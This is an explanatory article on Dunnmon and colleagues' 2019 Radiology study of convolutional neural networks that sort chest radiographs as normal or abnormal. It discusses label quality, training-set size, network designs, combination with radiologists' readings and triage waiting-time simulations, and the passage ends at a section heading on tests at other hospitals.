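# The 2019 Radiology study by Dunnmon and colleagues on neural networks for chest radiograph triage

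## The study's question, images and labels

In *Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Chest Radiographs*, Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues (2018) asked whether a computer model trained on one institution's ordinary records could sort chest radiographs (X-ray images) into normal and abnormal. Their network ranked a random abnormal image above a random normal one about 96% of the time, and did almost as well when they trained it on a tenth as many images.

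The six authors, Jared Dunnmon, Darvin Yi, Curtis Langlotz, Christopher Ré, Daniel Rubin and Matthew Lungren, worked at Stanford University. *Radiology* published the paper online on 13 November 2018 and in print in February 2019, so citations give either year. The study was retrospective. It used images that radiologists had already read, so the network did not affect any patient's care.

### Why hospitals want triage

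Chest radiographs make up 40% of diagnostic imaging worldwide, according to the Radiological Society of North America. In the United Kingdom, an estimated 330,000 X-rays at any given time have waited more than 30 days for a report. If radiologists read images in order of arrival, an image of a collapsed lung waits as long as one of a healthy lung. Triage means ordering the reading list so that images likely to be abnormal come first. Dunnmon's team had in mind places with no trained radiologist and clinics with too few to keep up.

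Triage shifts waiting from some patients to others without giving radiologists more time to read images. Giovanni Montana and colleagues simulated this shift using 15,887 chest radiographs and a model that predicted how urgent each one was. According to AuntMinnie's *AI can identify, triage abnormal chest x-rays*, critical images would have waited 2.7 days for a report instead of 11.2, urgent ones 4.1 instead of 7.6, and non-urgent ones 4.4 instead of 11.9. Normal images would have waited 13 days instead of 7.5, so an abnormal image that the model mistakes for normal can wait longer than it would have without the model.

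Dunnmon's network used fewer classes than Montana's, sorting images only into normal and abnormal. Its score reflects how likely an image is to be abnormal, not how urgently the patient needs a reading. An old but obvious rib fracture could therefore score higher than the faint edge of a collapsed lung.

### What the network learns and how to score it

A computer represents a radiograph as a grid of brightness values. In early attempts at automated reading, people had to decide which properties of the image mattered. In 1963, Lodwick and colleagues had a radiologist score the images from 514 examinations of lung cancer patients by eye, using a fixed list of features. A computer then predicted one-year survival from the scores.

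A convolutional neural network (CNN) learns its features from labelled examples. It slides small grids of adjustable weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds strongly wherever the patch beneath it matches the filter's pattern. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges and spots. Later layers take the earlier responses as their input, so they can respond to larger arrangements such as the outline of the heart, and the last layer produces a score between 0 and 1. During training, the program compares each score with the image's label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The network is given only the image and the label "normal" or "abnormal", with no definition of a nodule or a fracture, so it learns to use whatever in the image helps to predict the label.

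The model calls an image abnormal if its score is above a chosen cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the model calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal images that it calls normal. For example, if four abnormal images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five normal ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a sensitivity of 75% (three of four) and a specificity of 80% (four of five). Lowering the cut-off to 0.28 raises sensitivity to 100% but reduces specificity to 60%.

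The receiver operating characteristic curve plots this trade-off at every possible cut-off, with sensitivity on one axis and the share of normal images wrongly flagged on the other. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the abnormal image scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.85.

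### The images

The team collected 216,431 frontal radiographs (front or back views) taken at their own institution between 1998 and 2012. Each image came with the written report and the radiologist's label of normal or abnormal. All the images came from patients with no earlier imaging. That restriction probably improved the labels, since a radiologist with no older image for comparison must judge from much the same picture that the network receives. But it also excluded repeat images of patients who are X-rayed often, such as those in intensive care, and a working triage system would have to process many such images.

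The networks were standard designs that accept images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the team shrank every radiograph to that size. If a radiograph covers about 40 centimetres of the patient, each pixel then spans nearly 2 millimetres, and a 5-millimetre nodule is about three pixels wide. An enlarged heart or a large pool of fluid is still easy to see at this size, but a hairline fracture may be lost.

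Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the weights on a training set, choose settings (such as when to stop training) on a development set, and keep a test set for the final evaluation. Dunnmon's team trained on sets of 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 images, and also varied the size of the development set. They held out 533 images for the test.

Abnormal images may well have outnumbered normal ones. *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2020) used a later collection of 50,000 frontal chest radiographs from the same university, one per patient, and 80% were labeled abnormal. That proportion may not hold for the 216,431 images in the 2019 study. The proportion matters a good deal for triage, but changing it does not by itself change the AUC, which compares one abnormal image with one normal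 image at a time.

The risk of moving images that a model labels normal to the back of a reading list depends on the share of images that are abnormal, even when the model's AUC is the same. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 80 of the 100 images on one hospital's list are abnormal. The model flags 74 images and sends 26 to the back, and 8 of those 26, nearly one in three, are abnormal. At a hospital where only 20 of the 100 images are abnormal, the same model sends 74 to the back, and 2 of them are abnormal.

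### Two grades of label

Each image's training label, which the study calls a prospective label, was the mark that one radiologist gave the image when reading it in routine care. The main advantage of these labels is that they cost the researchers nothing extra. In their 2020 paper, Dunnmon and colleagues take 1 minute 38 seconds as the median time to read a chest radiograph. At that rate, one radiologist would need about 5,400 hours to relabel 200,000 images.

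The team had two radiologists relabel the 533 test images, which takes about 29 hours of their combined time. The 2020 paper, which reuses the same images, describes their labels as the "blinded consensus" of two radiologists with 5 and 20 years of training. "Blinded" ordinarily means that the readers did not see the earlier label or report. These expert labels formed the reference standard, the answers treated as correct when researchers score a model. A small test set makes the scores less precise. If about half of the 533 images were abnormal, an AUC of 0.96 would have a standard error of roughly 0.009, so a difference of 0.01 between two networks may be due to chance.

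The reason for using labels that take less work to produce for training, but not for testing, depends on what kind of mistakes those labels contain.

Start with random mistakes. Say that radiologists in routine care mark an abnormal image as normal with probability *a*, and a normal image as abnormal with probability *b*, whatever the image looks like. If *p* is the true chance that an image of a certain appearance is abnormal, then the chance that it carries an abnormal label is

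*b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*.

If both error rates are 10%, an image with a true 0.9 chance of being abnormal gets an abnormal label 82% of the time, and an image with a true 0.2 chance gets one 26% of the time. Given enough examples, a network trained on these labels will learn scores near 0.82 and 0.26. These probabilities are wrong, but they still rank the images correctly, and the AUC depends only on the ranking. The noise weakens the signal, so the network needs more images to learn it. Dunnmon and colleagues made the general point in 2020 that a larger volume of noisy training data can sometimes work better than a smaller amount of hand-labelled data.

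In a test set the same mistakes do lasting damage. Let *c* be the fraction of images labelled abnormal that are really normal, and *d* the fraction of images labelled normal that are really abnormal. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the model's scores, a model whose true AUC is *A* will appear to have an AUC of

0.5 + (1 − *c* − *d*) × (*A* − 0.5).

When *c* and *d* are both 10%, a model with a true AUC of 0.96 has a measured AUC of about 0.87, and even a perfect model can't measure above 0.90. A larger test set makes the measurement more precise but doesn't correct this error.

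Systematic labelling mistakes are worse than random ones because they depend on how the image looks. If radiologists on busy shifts tend to overlook small nodules behind the heart, images that appear to show one might be abnormal nine times in ten but labelled abnormal only three times in ten. The network would then learn to score these images near 0.3 and rank them below images that are less likely to show disease. Training on another 100,000 images from the same department would only reinforce the error. If the test labels also came from that department's routine readings, repeating the error would raise the network's measured accuracy. Fresh expert labels reduce this problem to the extent that the experts notice what their colleagues missed. But the experts looked at the same kind of image, so a tumour too faint for either group to see still counts as normal.

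Radiology Business' *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think* reports that Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, found mistakes of this sort in the labels of two public collections. ChestX-ray14 consists of chest radiographs labelled by software that scanned the written reports. Most of its images labelled "emphysema" showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, not the lung disease. The other collection, MURA, is closer to Dunnmon's data because it consists of bone radiographs marked normal or abnormal. Its labels were more reliable, but they too had systematic errors, in images with degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner's partial remedy was a second, smaller data set used only for testing, which is in effect what the 533 images were.

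There is also evidence that clean training labels can be worth the extra work. Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time* describes an experiment on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in which researchers trained three kinds of CNN on ChestX-ray14 twice, once with the software's labels and once with labels from four radiologists. On images from the same source, the networks trained on the radiologists' labels reached much higher AUCs. This is evidence against a general rule that more training data makes up for worse labels, but it applies less to Dunnmon's labels because those came from a radiologist looking at the image, not from software parsing text about it.

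The quality of the expert labels is harder to judge. A year after Dunnmon's paper, Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019) did considerably more to make theirs reliable. They trained models to detect four findings: pneumothorax, opacity, nodule or mass, and fracture. Software extracted most of the labels for their 657,954 training images from the reports, so they too saved radiologists' time on training labels. They tested the models on 1,818 images from an Indian hospital network and 1,962 from ChestX-ray14. According to Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, three radiologists reviewed every test image and then resolved their disagreements, a procedure known as adjudication.

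The experts disagreed often enough for this to matter. Health Exec's *AI models interpret chest x-rays using radiologist input* quotes Shravya Shetty, one of Majkowska's co-authors, as saying that "there is a lot of subjectivity in chest x-ray interpretation", and puts overall consensus after adjudication at 97%. RSNA's *AI Improves Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2019) reports that the panel discussions raised agreement among the experts and made the evaluation more reliable.

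Some of that agreement is built in, because people who discuss a case until they settle it will mostly end up agreeing. A confident senior colleague can also persuade the others to accept a wrong answer. A better check is to see whether a different panel would reach the same answer. Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, set up that comparison with 1,100 frontal chest radiographs and six radiologists. Each radiologist first read every image alone, looking for six findings, and then joined one of two panels of three that discussed their disagreements online. The researchers could then compare how reproducible single readings, majority votes and panel decisions were. Dunnmon's 533 labels came from one consensus between two readers, so they can't be used to measure how often another pair would have decided differently, and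 "abnormal" leaves more room for such differences than "fracture" does.

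## Experiments on training-set size and network design

Dunnmon's team investigated how many labelled images to collect and which network to train on them, both of which a hospital would need to know to copy the Stanford system. They trained many versions and scored each on the same 533 expert-labelled images.

### Training-set size

In the main comparison, Dunnmon and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the number of training images.

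| Training images | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly | Compared with 200,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.84 | 16% | significantly worse (P < .005) |
| 20,000 | 0.95 | 5% | no significant difference (P > .05) |
| 200,000 | 0.96 | 4% | |

The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two networks were equally good. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 20,000 images removed more than two thirds of the ranking errors. Adding another 180,000 labelled images, for a total of 200,000, removed about a fifth of the remaining errors.

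A P value above .05 means that chance could plausibly explain the gap. It doesn't mean that the two networks perform equally well. A standard approximation shows how large a real difference 533 images could miss. For a model with AUC *A*, tested on *m* abnormal and *n* normal images, the squared standard error is

[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*).

Here *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) estimates the chance that two random abnormal images both score higher than one random normal image, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) estimates the chance that one random abnormal image scores higher than two random normal ones.

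If 267 of the 533 test images were abnormal and 266 normal, then with *A* = 0.95, *Q*₁ is 0.905 and *Q*₂ is 0.926. This gives a standard error of 0.0098 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.93 to 0.97. A larger share of abnormal images would change the standard error only slightly, to 0.0087 if 80% were abnormal.

Comparing two networks on the same images is somewhat more precise, because an unusually hard set of images lowers both scores. If the errors in the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5 (another assumption), the gap of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.009 and a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.028. So the network trained on 20,000 images might be slightly better than the one trained on 200,000. Or the true AUCs might be something like 0.940 and 0.968, in which case the smaller training set nearly doubles the ranking errors. The gap between 2,000 and 200,000 images is not in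 doubt, because it is more than six standard errors wide even if the errors are uncorrelated.

To show that two networks perform about equally well, researchers would have to choose the largest gap they could accept and check that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls below it. With a limit of 0.02 and an observed gap of 0.01, this would take about 1,800 test images, close to the size of each of the two test sets that Majkowska and colleagues used.

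### Network design

The team also compared three published designs. AlexNet (2012) passes an image through eight layers in sequence. ResNet-18 (2016) has 18 layers, with shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. DenseNet-121 (2017) has 121 layers, and each layer receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. DenseNet-121 scored highest and AlexNet lowest, but the differences were very small.

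An older technique, a bag-of-words classifier, came fairly close to the neural networks, with an AUC of 0.93. It sorts small patches of an image into types and counts the patches of each type. A support vector machine then finds the boundary that best separates the counts of normal and abnormal training images. Such counts usually reflect what the patches look like but not where they are, so much of the difference between normal and abnormal radiographs is probably visible in local texture.

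Tang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, repeated the comparison with more designs and only about 8,500 training images. They took their images from ChestX-ray14 and tested on 1,344 of them, using the majority vote of three radiologists as the reference standard. AlexNet did significantly worse than every other network, with an AUC of 0.974. DenseNet-121 had the highest AUC, 0.987, but did not differ significantly from ResNet-18 or three other designs. Tang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks help more when a model sorts images into many categories.

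*CheXtransfer* (2021) found similarly small differences on CheXpert, another public collection of chest radiographs. Without pretraining, the largest and smallest networks in a family differed by 0.003 to 0.005 in AUC, and different families differed by more than 0.006. A test on 533 images cannot reliably detect gaps this small, so it is reasonable to choose between the newer designs by their computing requirements. Dunnmon and colleagues used ResNet-18 in their 2020 follow-up and could train it on 50,000 radiographs in about six hours on a single graphics processor.

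### Starting weights

Training can start from random weights ("from scratch") or from the weights of a network already trained on another task ("pretraining"). Pretraining usually uses ImageNet, commonly a subset of about 1.3 million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. Filters that respond to edges and textures are useful for both radiographs and photographs of animals and vehicles, even though the two kinds of image look nothing alike.

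According to Tang and colleagues, Dunnmon's pretrained ResNet-18 reached an AUC of 0.94 with 18,000 training images, and the same network trained from scratch reached 0.90. With 180,000 images, the difference was no longer significant. Pretraining seems to have given the network much of what it would otherwise have had to learn from extra labelled radiographs. The main result about training-set size, that 20,000 images come close to 200,000, therefore probably holds only if the network is pretrained.

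The run that scored 0.94 used a development set of 200 images. Its score is close to the 0.95 in the main comparison at a similar training size, which suggests that a hospital could keep its development set small and use nearly all its labelled images for training.

Pretraining helped less in other experiments. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, it raised every network's AUC by only 0.005 to 0.009, perhaps because the networks trained from scratch already scored about 0.97 or higher. The average gain in *CheXtransfer* was 0.016, and smaller networks tended to gain more.

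### Training labels from written reports

Many hospitals keep only written reports, without a separate normal or abnormal label. In 2020, Dunnmon and colleagues tested whether reports alone could provide training labels.

Their method, cross-modal data programming, starts with simple rules for reading reports. A radiology fellow wrote 20 rules in less than eight hours, using 200 labelled reports to check them, and a computer science student helped turn them into code. A rule might label a report abnormal if it contains a word beginning with "pneumo", or normal if it is short. Rules can contradict one another or give no answer, so a statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. To see how this works without the true labels, suppose three rules always give an answer and make independent errors. For two rules with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, the rate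 of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1). The three pairs give three equations for three unknown accuracies, which have one solution if every rule does better than chance. The statistical model then combines the rules' answers into a probability that each report describes an abnormal image. A second model, which reads the whole report, learns to predict this probability and can therefore label reports to which no rule applied. Its predictions become the training labels for the image network, which needs only the radiograph after training.

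The team trained ResNet-18 on 50,000 radiographs with these labels and again with the radiologists' original marks, then tested both versions on the 533 test images from the first study. The AUCs did not differ significantly (P > .38). Dunnmon and colleagues describe results like this as "statistical equivalence", which is too strong a claim for a test of this size. The saving in labour is much clearer, since one radiologist would need about 1,360 hours to read and label 50,000 images.

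Most of the benefit for chest radiographs came from the model that read whole reports. Image networks trained on its labels had AUCs about 0.04 higher than networks trained on the output of the rules alone. Abnormal chest radiographs can show many different conditions, so 20 rules leave many reports without a label. Training the report-reading model on weighted rules instead of a simple majority vote changed the AUC by only 0.01. The image network kept improving as the team added radiographs labelled this way, at about the same rate as with the radiologists' labels and with no further work from the fellow.

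### One hospital's images or many hospitals'

Dunnmon's team concluded that about 20,000 images, each labelled once in routine care, are enough to train a high-performing classifier. Many hospitals have that many in their archives, so each could train its own network on data that reflect its own machines, patients and reporting habits. The network would not have to work anywhere else, which is an advantage because networks often do worse on unfamiliar data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a drop in performance at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons.

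Bram van Ginneken, an imaging researcher at Radboud University Medical Center, discussed this idea in an editorial in the same issue of *Radiology*. He found the results compelling. But he noted that training a separate system at every hospital conflicts with the accepted view, held by regulators and the journal, that developers should validate medical software on large data sets from many centres. He expected a widely usable triage system to need far more than 200,000 images, from many institutions, to cover the differences between hospitals and include enough examples of rare findings. He also wanted networks that use full-resolution images and locate specific abnormalities, which would require people to mark these on many training images.

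The training-size experiment could easily miss improvements on rare findings. If a condition appears in one radiograph in 1,000, a training set of 20,000 has about 20 examples and a set of 200,000 has about 200, but a test set of 533 has a 59% chance of containing none. The extra 180,000 images could therefore have made the network much better at recognising that condition without changing its measured AUC.

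Tang and colleagues trained networks on images 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels wide and found no significant differences in AUC. Their test set mixed large abnormalities with small ones, though, so an improvement confined to tiny nodules might not have shown up in the overall AUC.

The number of training images needed also depends on what counts as abnormal. Tang and colleagues reached higher AUCs with about 8,500 training images than Dunnmon's team did with 200,000, but the tasks were different. For instance, Tang's team counted images with chest tubes or healed rib fractures as normal if nothing else was wrong. In another experiment, they used 21,152 images that radiologists had relabelled, and the AUC was 0.949. When they left out the abnormal images that showed no lung opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), the AUC rose to 0.980, although only 11,652 images remained for training and validation.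 The narrower definition of abnormal made the task easier, which more than offset the loss of data.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether local training helps. They took a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, and applied it to 432 radiographs from Indiana University's hospitals, half of them abnormal. The AUC was 0.9442. After they fine-tuned the network by training it further on 3,381 Indiana images, the AUC was 0.9444.

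At a fixed cut-off of 0.5, fine-tuning lowered the network's sensitivity from 92.6% to 87.0%, so it missed 28 abnormal radiographs instead of 16. Fine-tuning also raised specificity from 83.3% to 91.2%, so the network wrongly flagged 19 normal radiographs instead of 36. This could well be worse for triage. A hospital could undo much of the change by lowering the cut-off, which requires some local labelled images but no further training.

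Local data helped much more when the patients were very different from those the network was first trained on. A network that Tang and colleagues had trained on adults reached an AUC of 0.916 at distinguishing normal radiographs from those showing pneumonia in children at a hospital in Guangzhou. Training on the children's images alone gave 0.975, and training the adult network further on those images gave 0.985.

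Developers have since worked at the scale that van Ginneken had in mind. Majkowska and colleagues used one data set with 759,611 images from a hospital network spread over several cities. A hospital could also label fewer of its own images by adapting a network already trained on a large collection from many institutions. *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest X-ray Models using Less Data* describes networks pretrained on chest radiographs and then adapted to 10 prediction tasks, including fractures and tuberculosis, with images from India, the United States and China. This approach needed up to 688 times fewer labelled images than pretraining on non-medical images, and in one setting 45 radiographs were enough for an AUC of 0.95.

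## Comparison with radiologists and analysis of errors

Each of the 533 test images also had its original prospective label, so Dunnmon's team could score the routine readings against the expert labels, just as they scored the network. The best network classified a slightly smaller share of the images correctly than the routine readings did.

### Routine readings as the human standard

The study seems not to have included a separate reader test, in which radiologists read the test images for the study. Tang and colleagues, who extended the work, list no such test among its comparisons. They do list a comparison between the consensus labels and the label of the attending radiologist who wrote the original report.

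In a reader test, several radiologists read the same images under the same conditions, usually with no more information than the model has. Routine labels are a looser measure because they come from whoever was on duty, so they reflect a department's output rather than one person's skill. The radiologist may have known why the patient needed an X-ray and may have had a side view, while the network had one reduced-size frontal image. But radiologists in routine care also work under time pressure, and the treating doctor relies more on the written report than on a one-word label. Some of the "errors" may also be differences in definition. For example, a radiologist may see a long-healed fracture but mark it as normal because it needs no treatment.

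A slight difference in accuracy on 533 images is weak evidence that either the neural network or the radiologists are better. The uncertainty depends on how many images only one of them classified correctly. If there were 60 such images, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way, so a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

### Averaging the score with the radiologist's label

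Dunnmon and colleagues built the study's best classifier by averaging the network's score with the prospective label from the routine reading, counting abnormal as 1 and normal as 0. This raised the AUC from 0.96 for the network alone to 0.98 (P < .005), which halves the share of abnormal–normal pairs of radiographs ranked in the wrong order. The combination was also more accurate than the routine readings alone.

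If the network's score is *s* and the radiologist's label is *y*, the combined score is

(*s* + *y*) / 2.

Images that the radiologist called abnormal get a combined score between 0.5 and 1, and those called normal get one between 0 and 0.5. The network can therefore change the order of images only within each group, and a cut-off of 0.5 returns the radiologist's own calls.

A hypothetical example shows why the AUC still rises. Suppose the radiologist's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and that when the radiologist gives two images the same label, the network ranks the abnormal one higher 90% of the time. If we pick one abnormal and one normal image at random, there are four possibilities.

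| Radiologist's label for the abnormal image | Radiologist's label for the normal image | Share of pairs | Correctly ranked by the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Normal | 81% | 100% |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 9% | 90% |
| Normal | Normal | 9% | 90% |
| Normal | Abnormal | 1% | 0% |

The radiologist's labels alone rank 81% of the pairs correctly and leave 18% tied. A tie counts as half a success, so their AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Breaking 90% of those ties correctly gives a combined AUC of 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9, or about 0.97.

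Combining the network's scores with the radiologists' labels will improve on the labels alone whenever the network breaks ties between images with the same label better than chance, so this improvement is almost guaranteed. A radiologist who rated each image from 0 to 100 would break most of these ties without a network. The improvement over the network alone is more informative, because it shows that the radiologists' labels contained information that the network's scores did not.

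The gain in accuracy must come from a cut-off other than 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 keeps every image the radiologist flagged and adds those the radiologist called normal but the network scored above 0.8. Raising it to 0.6 removes flagged images the network scored below 0.2. A single cut-off can therefore correct some missed abnormalities or some false alarms, but not both.

Equal weighting also gives the radiologist's label too much influence when the network is very confident. Suppose the network's scores are accurate probabilities, and the radiologist has the same 90% sensitivity and specificity but makes errors unrelated to the network's. A label of "abnormal" then multiplies the odds of abnormality by 9, and a label of "normal" divides them by 9. An image with a network score of 0.05 that the radiologist calls abnormal has a 32% chance of being abnormal, while one with a score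 of 0.95 that the radiologist calls normal has a 68% chance. Averaging nevertheless ranks the first image higher, at 0.525 against 0.475. Real errors probably overlap, since faint abnormalities are hard for both the radiologist and the network to detect, but giving the network more weight could still improve the ranking.

In Health Imaging's *Stanford researchers find more data isn't better when training AI to classify*, Dunnmon and colleagues describe the average as "a simple mechanism to combine physician judgment with deep learning algorithms". It can't be used for triage, though, because it needs a label from a radiologist who has already read the image. The relevant AUC for ordering unread images is therefore the network's 0.96 rather than the average's 0.98.

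The combination could still serve as a second check. Suppose a radiologist with the same error rates has read 1,000 images, half of them abnormal. Of the 500 images that the radiologist called normal, 50 are abnormal. If the network scores 20 of those 50 and 9 of the 450 normal images above 0.8, a colleague could find 20 missed abnormalities by rereading only 29 images.

In hospitals with a "red dot" system, radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) flag images that look abnormal before a radiologist reads them. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* notes that general practitioners and other physicians also often make the first interpretation. A hospital could combine these early opinions with the network's score in time for triage, but averaging the two equally might make the ranking worse. If the first reader has a sensitivity and a specificity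 of only 70%, the reader will put 9% of pairs of one abnormal and one normal image in the wrong order, and the network's score can't reverse them. The combined AUC therefore can't exceed 0.91, so a network with an AUC of 0.96 would do better by itself.

### Errors and activation maps

Dunnmon's team also examined individual radiographs to see where the network went wrong and which parts of an image influenced it. They found that clinically relevant regions strongly influenced the network, but that it "did not reliably generalize beyond thoracic disease".

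This limitation matters because a chest radiograph usually includes parts of the shoulders, neck and upper abdomen. A radiologist might call an image abnormal because of a dislocated shoulder, or because of air under the diaphragm, which can mean a perforated bowel. Such cases are probably much rarer in the training data than pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, and the label "abnormal" doesn't specify where in the image the abnormality is. A patient with a perforated bowel and clear lungs could therefore get a low score and wait longer under triage.

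A high overall AUC can hide this kind of failure. Suppose 5% of the abnormal images show only non-thoracic problems, and the network ranks these no better than chance. If its AUC on the other abnormal images is 0.984, its overall AUC will still be 0.96. Dunnmon later worked on the general problem, called hidden stratification, in which a model performs much worse on an unlabelled subgroup than it does on average.

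The team also compared performance across types of disease, but the test set of 533 images had few examples of each. For example, if the network flagged 16 of 20 images with a given condition, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%.

To see which regions influence a network, researchers often use class activation mapping. The last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-18 produces a set of grids, each recording how strongly one learned feature responds at each position. The network averages each grid, multiplies the average by a weight, and adds up the results to get its score (before converting it to a value between 0 and 1). If *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) is the response of feature *k* at a given position and *w*ₖ is its weight for "abnormal", the map is

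*M*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*).

The average of *M* over all positions equals the network's score, apart from a constant, so the map shows how much each region of the image contributes to the score. Software then displays the map as a coloured overlay on the radiograph.

The heat map overlaid on the radiograph is less precise than it looks. For an image 224 pixels wide, ResNet-18's last convolutional layer produces a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. If the radiograph covers 40 centimetres of the patient, each cell is nearly 6 centimetres wide, and the response in a cell can also depend on pixels outside it. A bright patch over the upper left lung shows a radiologist roughly where to look, but not whether the network responded to a nodule, a rib or a tube.

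Even a map that highlights the right area doesn't prove that the network used a sign of disease. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, so a network that has learned to recognise drains may highlight the correct side. The drain is a spurious correlate, meaning that it occurs with the diagnosis in the data but isn't a sign of the disease. Researchers could test for this by digitally removing the drain to see whether the score falls, or by measuring the network's sensitivity on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain yet.

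The small input size makes this concern more serious. In *Network output visualization to uncover limitations of deep learning detection of pneumothorax*, Crosby, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that a collapsed lung may show only as a fine line at the lung's edge and a change in texture beyond it. These signs are typically not visible at 224 by 224 or 256 by 256 pixels, yet researchers using such images had reported high performance at detecting the condition. Dunnmon's networks also used 224 by 224 images. They might still recognise a large collapse from the lung's overall shape, but when the line is not visible, a correct answer must depend on something else in the image.

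Activation maps are better at revealing shortcuts than at ruling them out. Zech and colleagues used them to find that their pneumonia network relied partly on metal markers in the images, which are unrelated to the disease. A map with no suspicious patches is weaker evidence that a network uses no shortcuts, since a misleading feature may lie inside the lungs or appear only in images that nobody inspected. A network may also rely on different features in another hospital's images.

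### Waiting times

Dunnmon and colleagues called for validation of their results in other patient populations. All their images came from one institution, and the study measured how well the network classified them, not whether any patient would get a report sooner.

For a fixed list of images, the AUC does determine the average place of an abnormal image. Suppose radiologists read *m* abnormal and *n* normal images in order of the network's score. On average, half of the other abnormal images and a fraction 1 − AUC of the normal ones will come before any given abnormal image. Its average place is therefore

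1 + (*m* − 1)/2 + (1 − AUC) × *n*.

With 20 abnormal and 80 normal images and an AUC of 0.96, the average abnormal image comes about 14th, instead of about 50th in random order. With 80 abnormal and 20 normal images, it comes about 41st, so triage helps much less when most images are abnormal. The formula also helps in interpreting the results on training-set size, because it shows that lowering the AUC from 0.96 to 0.95 would move the average abnormal image back by less than one place, even with 80 normal images.

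New images keep joining a real reading list, and those with high scores can repeatedly push back an older image with a low score. *Automated Triaging of Adult Chest Radiographs with Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), by Mauro Annarumma, Giovanni Montana and colleagues, examined waiting times directly in a simulation, in which the average wait for a critical image fell from 11.2 days to 2.7.

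The researchers used 470,388 consecutive adult radiographs taken from 2007 to 2017 at two London hospitals, Guy's and St Thomas'. AuntMinnie reports that they divided the 413,403 images from before April 2016 into training (about 80%), testing and validation sets, and kept the later images for the simulation. Splitting the data by date imitates real use better than splitting it at random, because a hospital always applies a model to images taken after the model was trained.

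Language-processing software read the written reports and gave each image one of four priorities. RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Shows Potential for Triaging Chest X-rays* (2019) reports that about 8% were critical, 40% urgent, 26% non-urgent and 26% normal. Two CNNs working at different image sizes then learned to predict the priority from the image alone. In the simulation, the system inserted each new image into the reading list by predicted priority.

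The system's AUC for separating normal from abnormal images was 0.94. Its test labels came from software rather than a new expert reading, so the score doesn't show that it is worse than Dunnmon's network. If 2% of the images in each class were mislabeled at random, a network with a true AUC of 0.96 would also score 0.94.

The system's main weakness was in recognising the most serious cases. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays*, sensitivity for critical images was 65% and specificity was 94%, so it gave about a third of critical images a lower priority. It correctly identified 71% of normal images and mistook 5% of abnormal ones for normal.

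Health Imaging's *AI saves radiologists time by triaging chest x-rays* also reports that 73% of the images ranked as normal were normal, and that 99% of the rest were abnormal. These percentages are inconsistent with the other reported figures. By those figures, 1,000 images would include 260 normal and 740 abnormal ones, and the system would rank 185 of the normal images and 37 of the abnormal ones as normal. The two percentages would then be 83% and 90%. On either set of figures, at least one in six of the images ranked as normal was abnormal.

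Some of these apparent mistakes were labeling errors. Radiologists reviewed images that the system had ranked as normal despite a critical or urgent label, and they judged four of the five critical images and 36 of the 95 urgent ones to be normal, according to *Real time triaging of adult chest radiographs*. In one case, the original report described a suspected collapsed lung, but three independent radiologists agreed that the image was normal. Other mistakes were real, including a missed area of consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) behind the heart.

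The simulated waiting times may also overstate the benefit of triage for critical images. If the four priorities had the same shares in the simulation as in the rest of the data, the average wait over all images fell from about 9.0 days to 6.4. Changing the reading order can't lower the average by itself, because it only shifts waiting from some images to others. Either normal images made up about half of the simulated list, or the simulated department worked through its list faster than the real one had. In the second case, some of the improvement for critical images came from faster reporting rather than triage.

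An earlier report also doesn't always mean earlier treatment, since an emergency doctor may look at the image and act before the radiologist's report arrives. RSNA reports that Montana's group planned to test the software prospectively at several centres, where researchers could measure such effects.

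## Later tests at other hospitals and in patient subgroups

Dunnmon's team trained and tested its networks on images from one institution and judged them mainly by average performance. Other researchers tested similar networks at outside hospitals and on particular groups of patients, often with worse results. Their findings show how an evaluation like the 2019 study's can mislead, but they don't show how the Stanford network would have performed elsewhere.

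### Other hospitals

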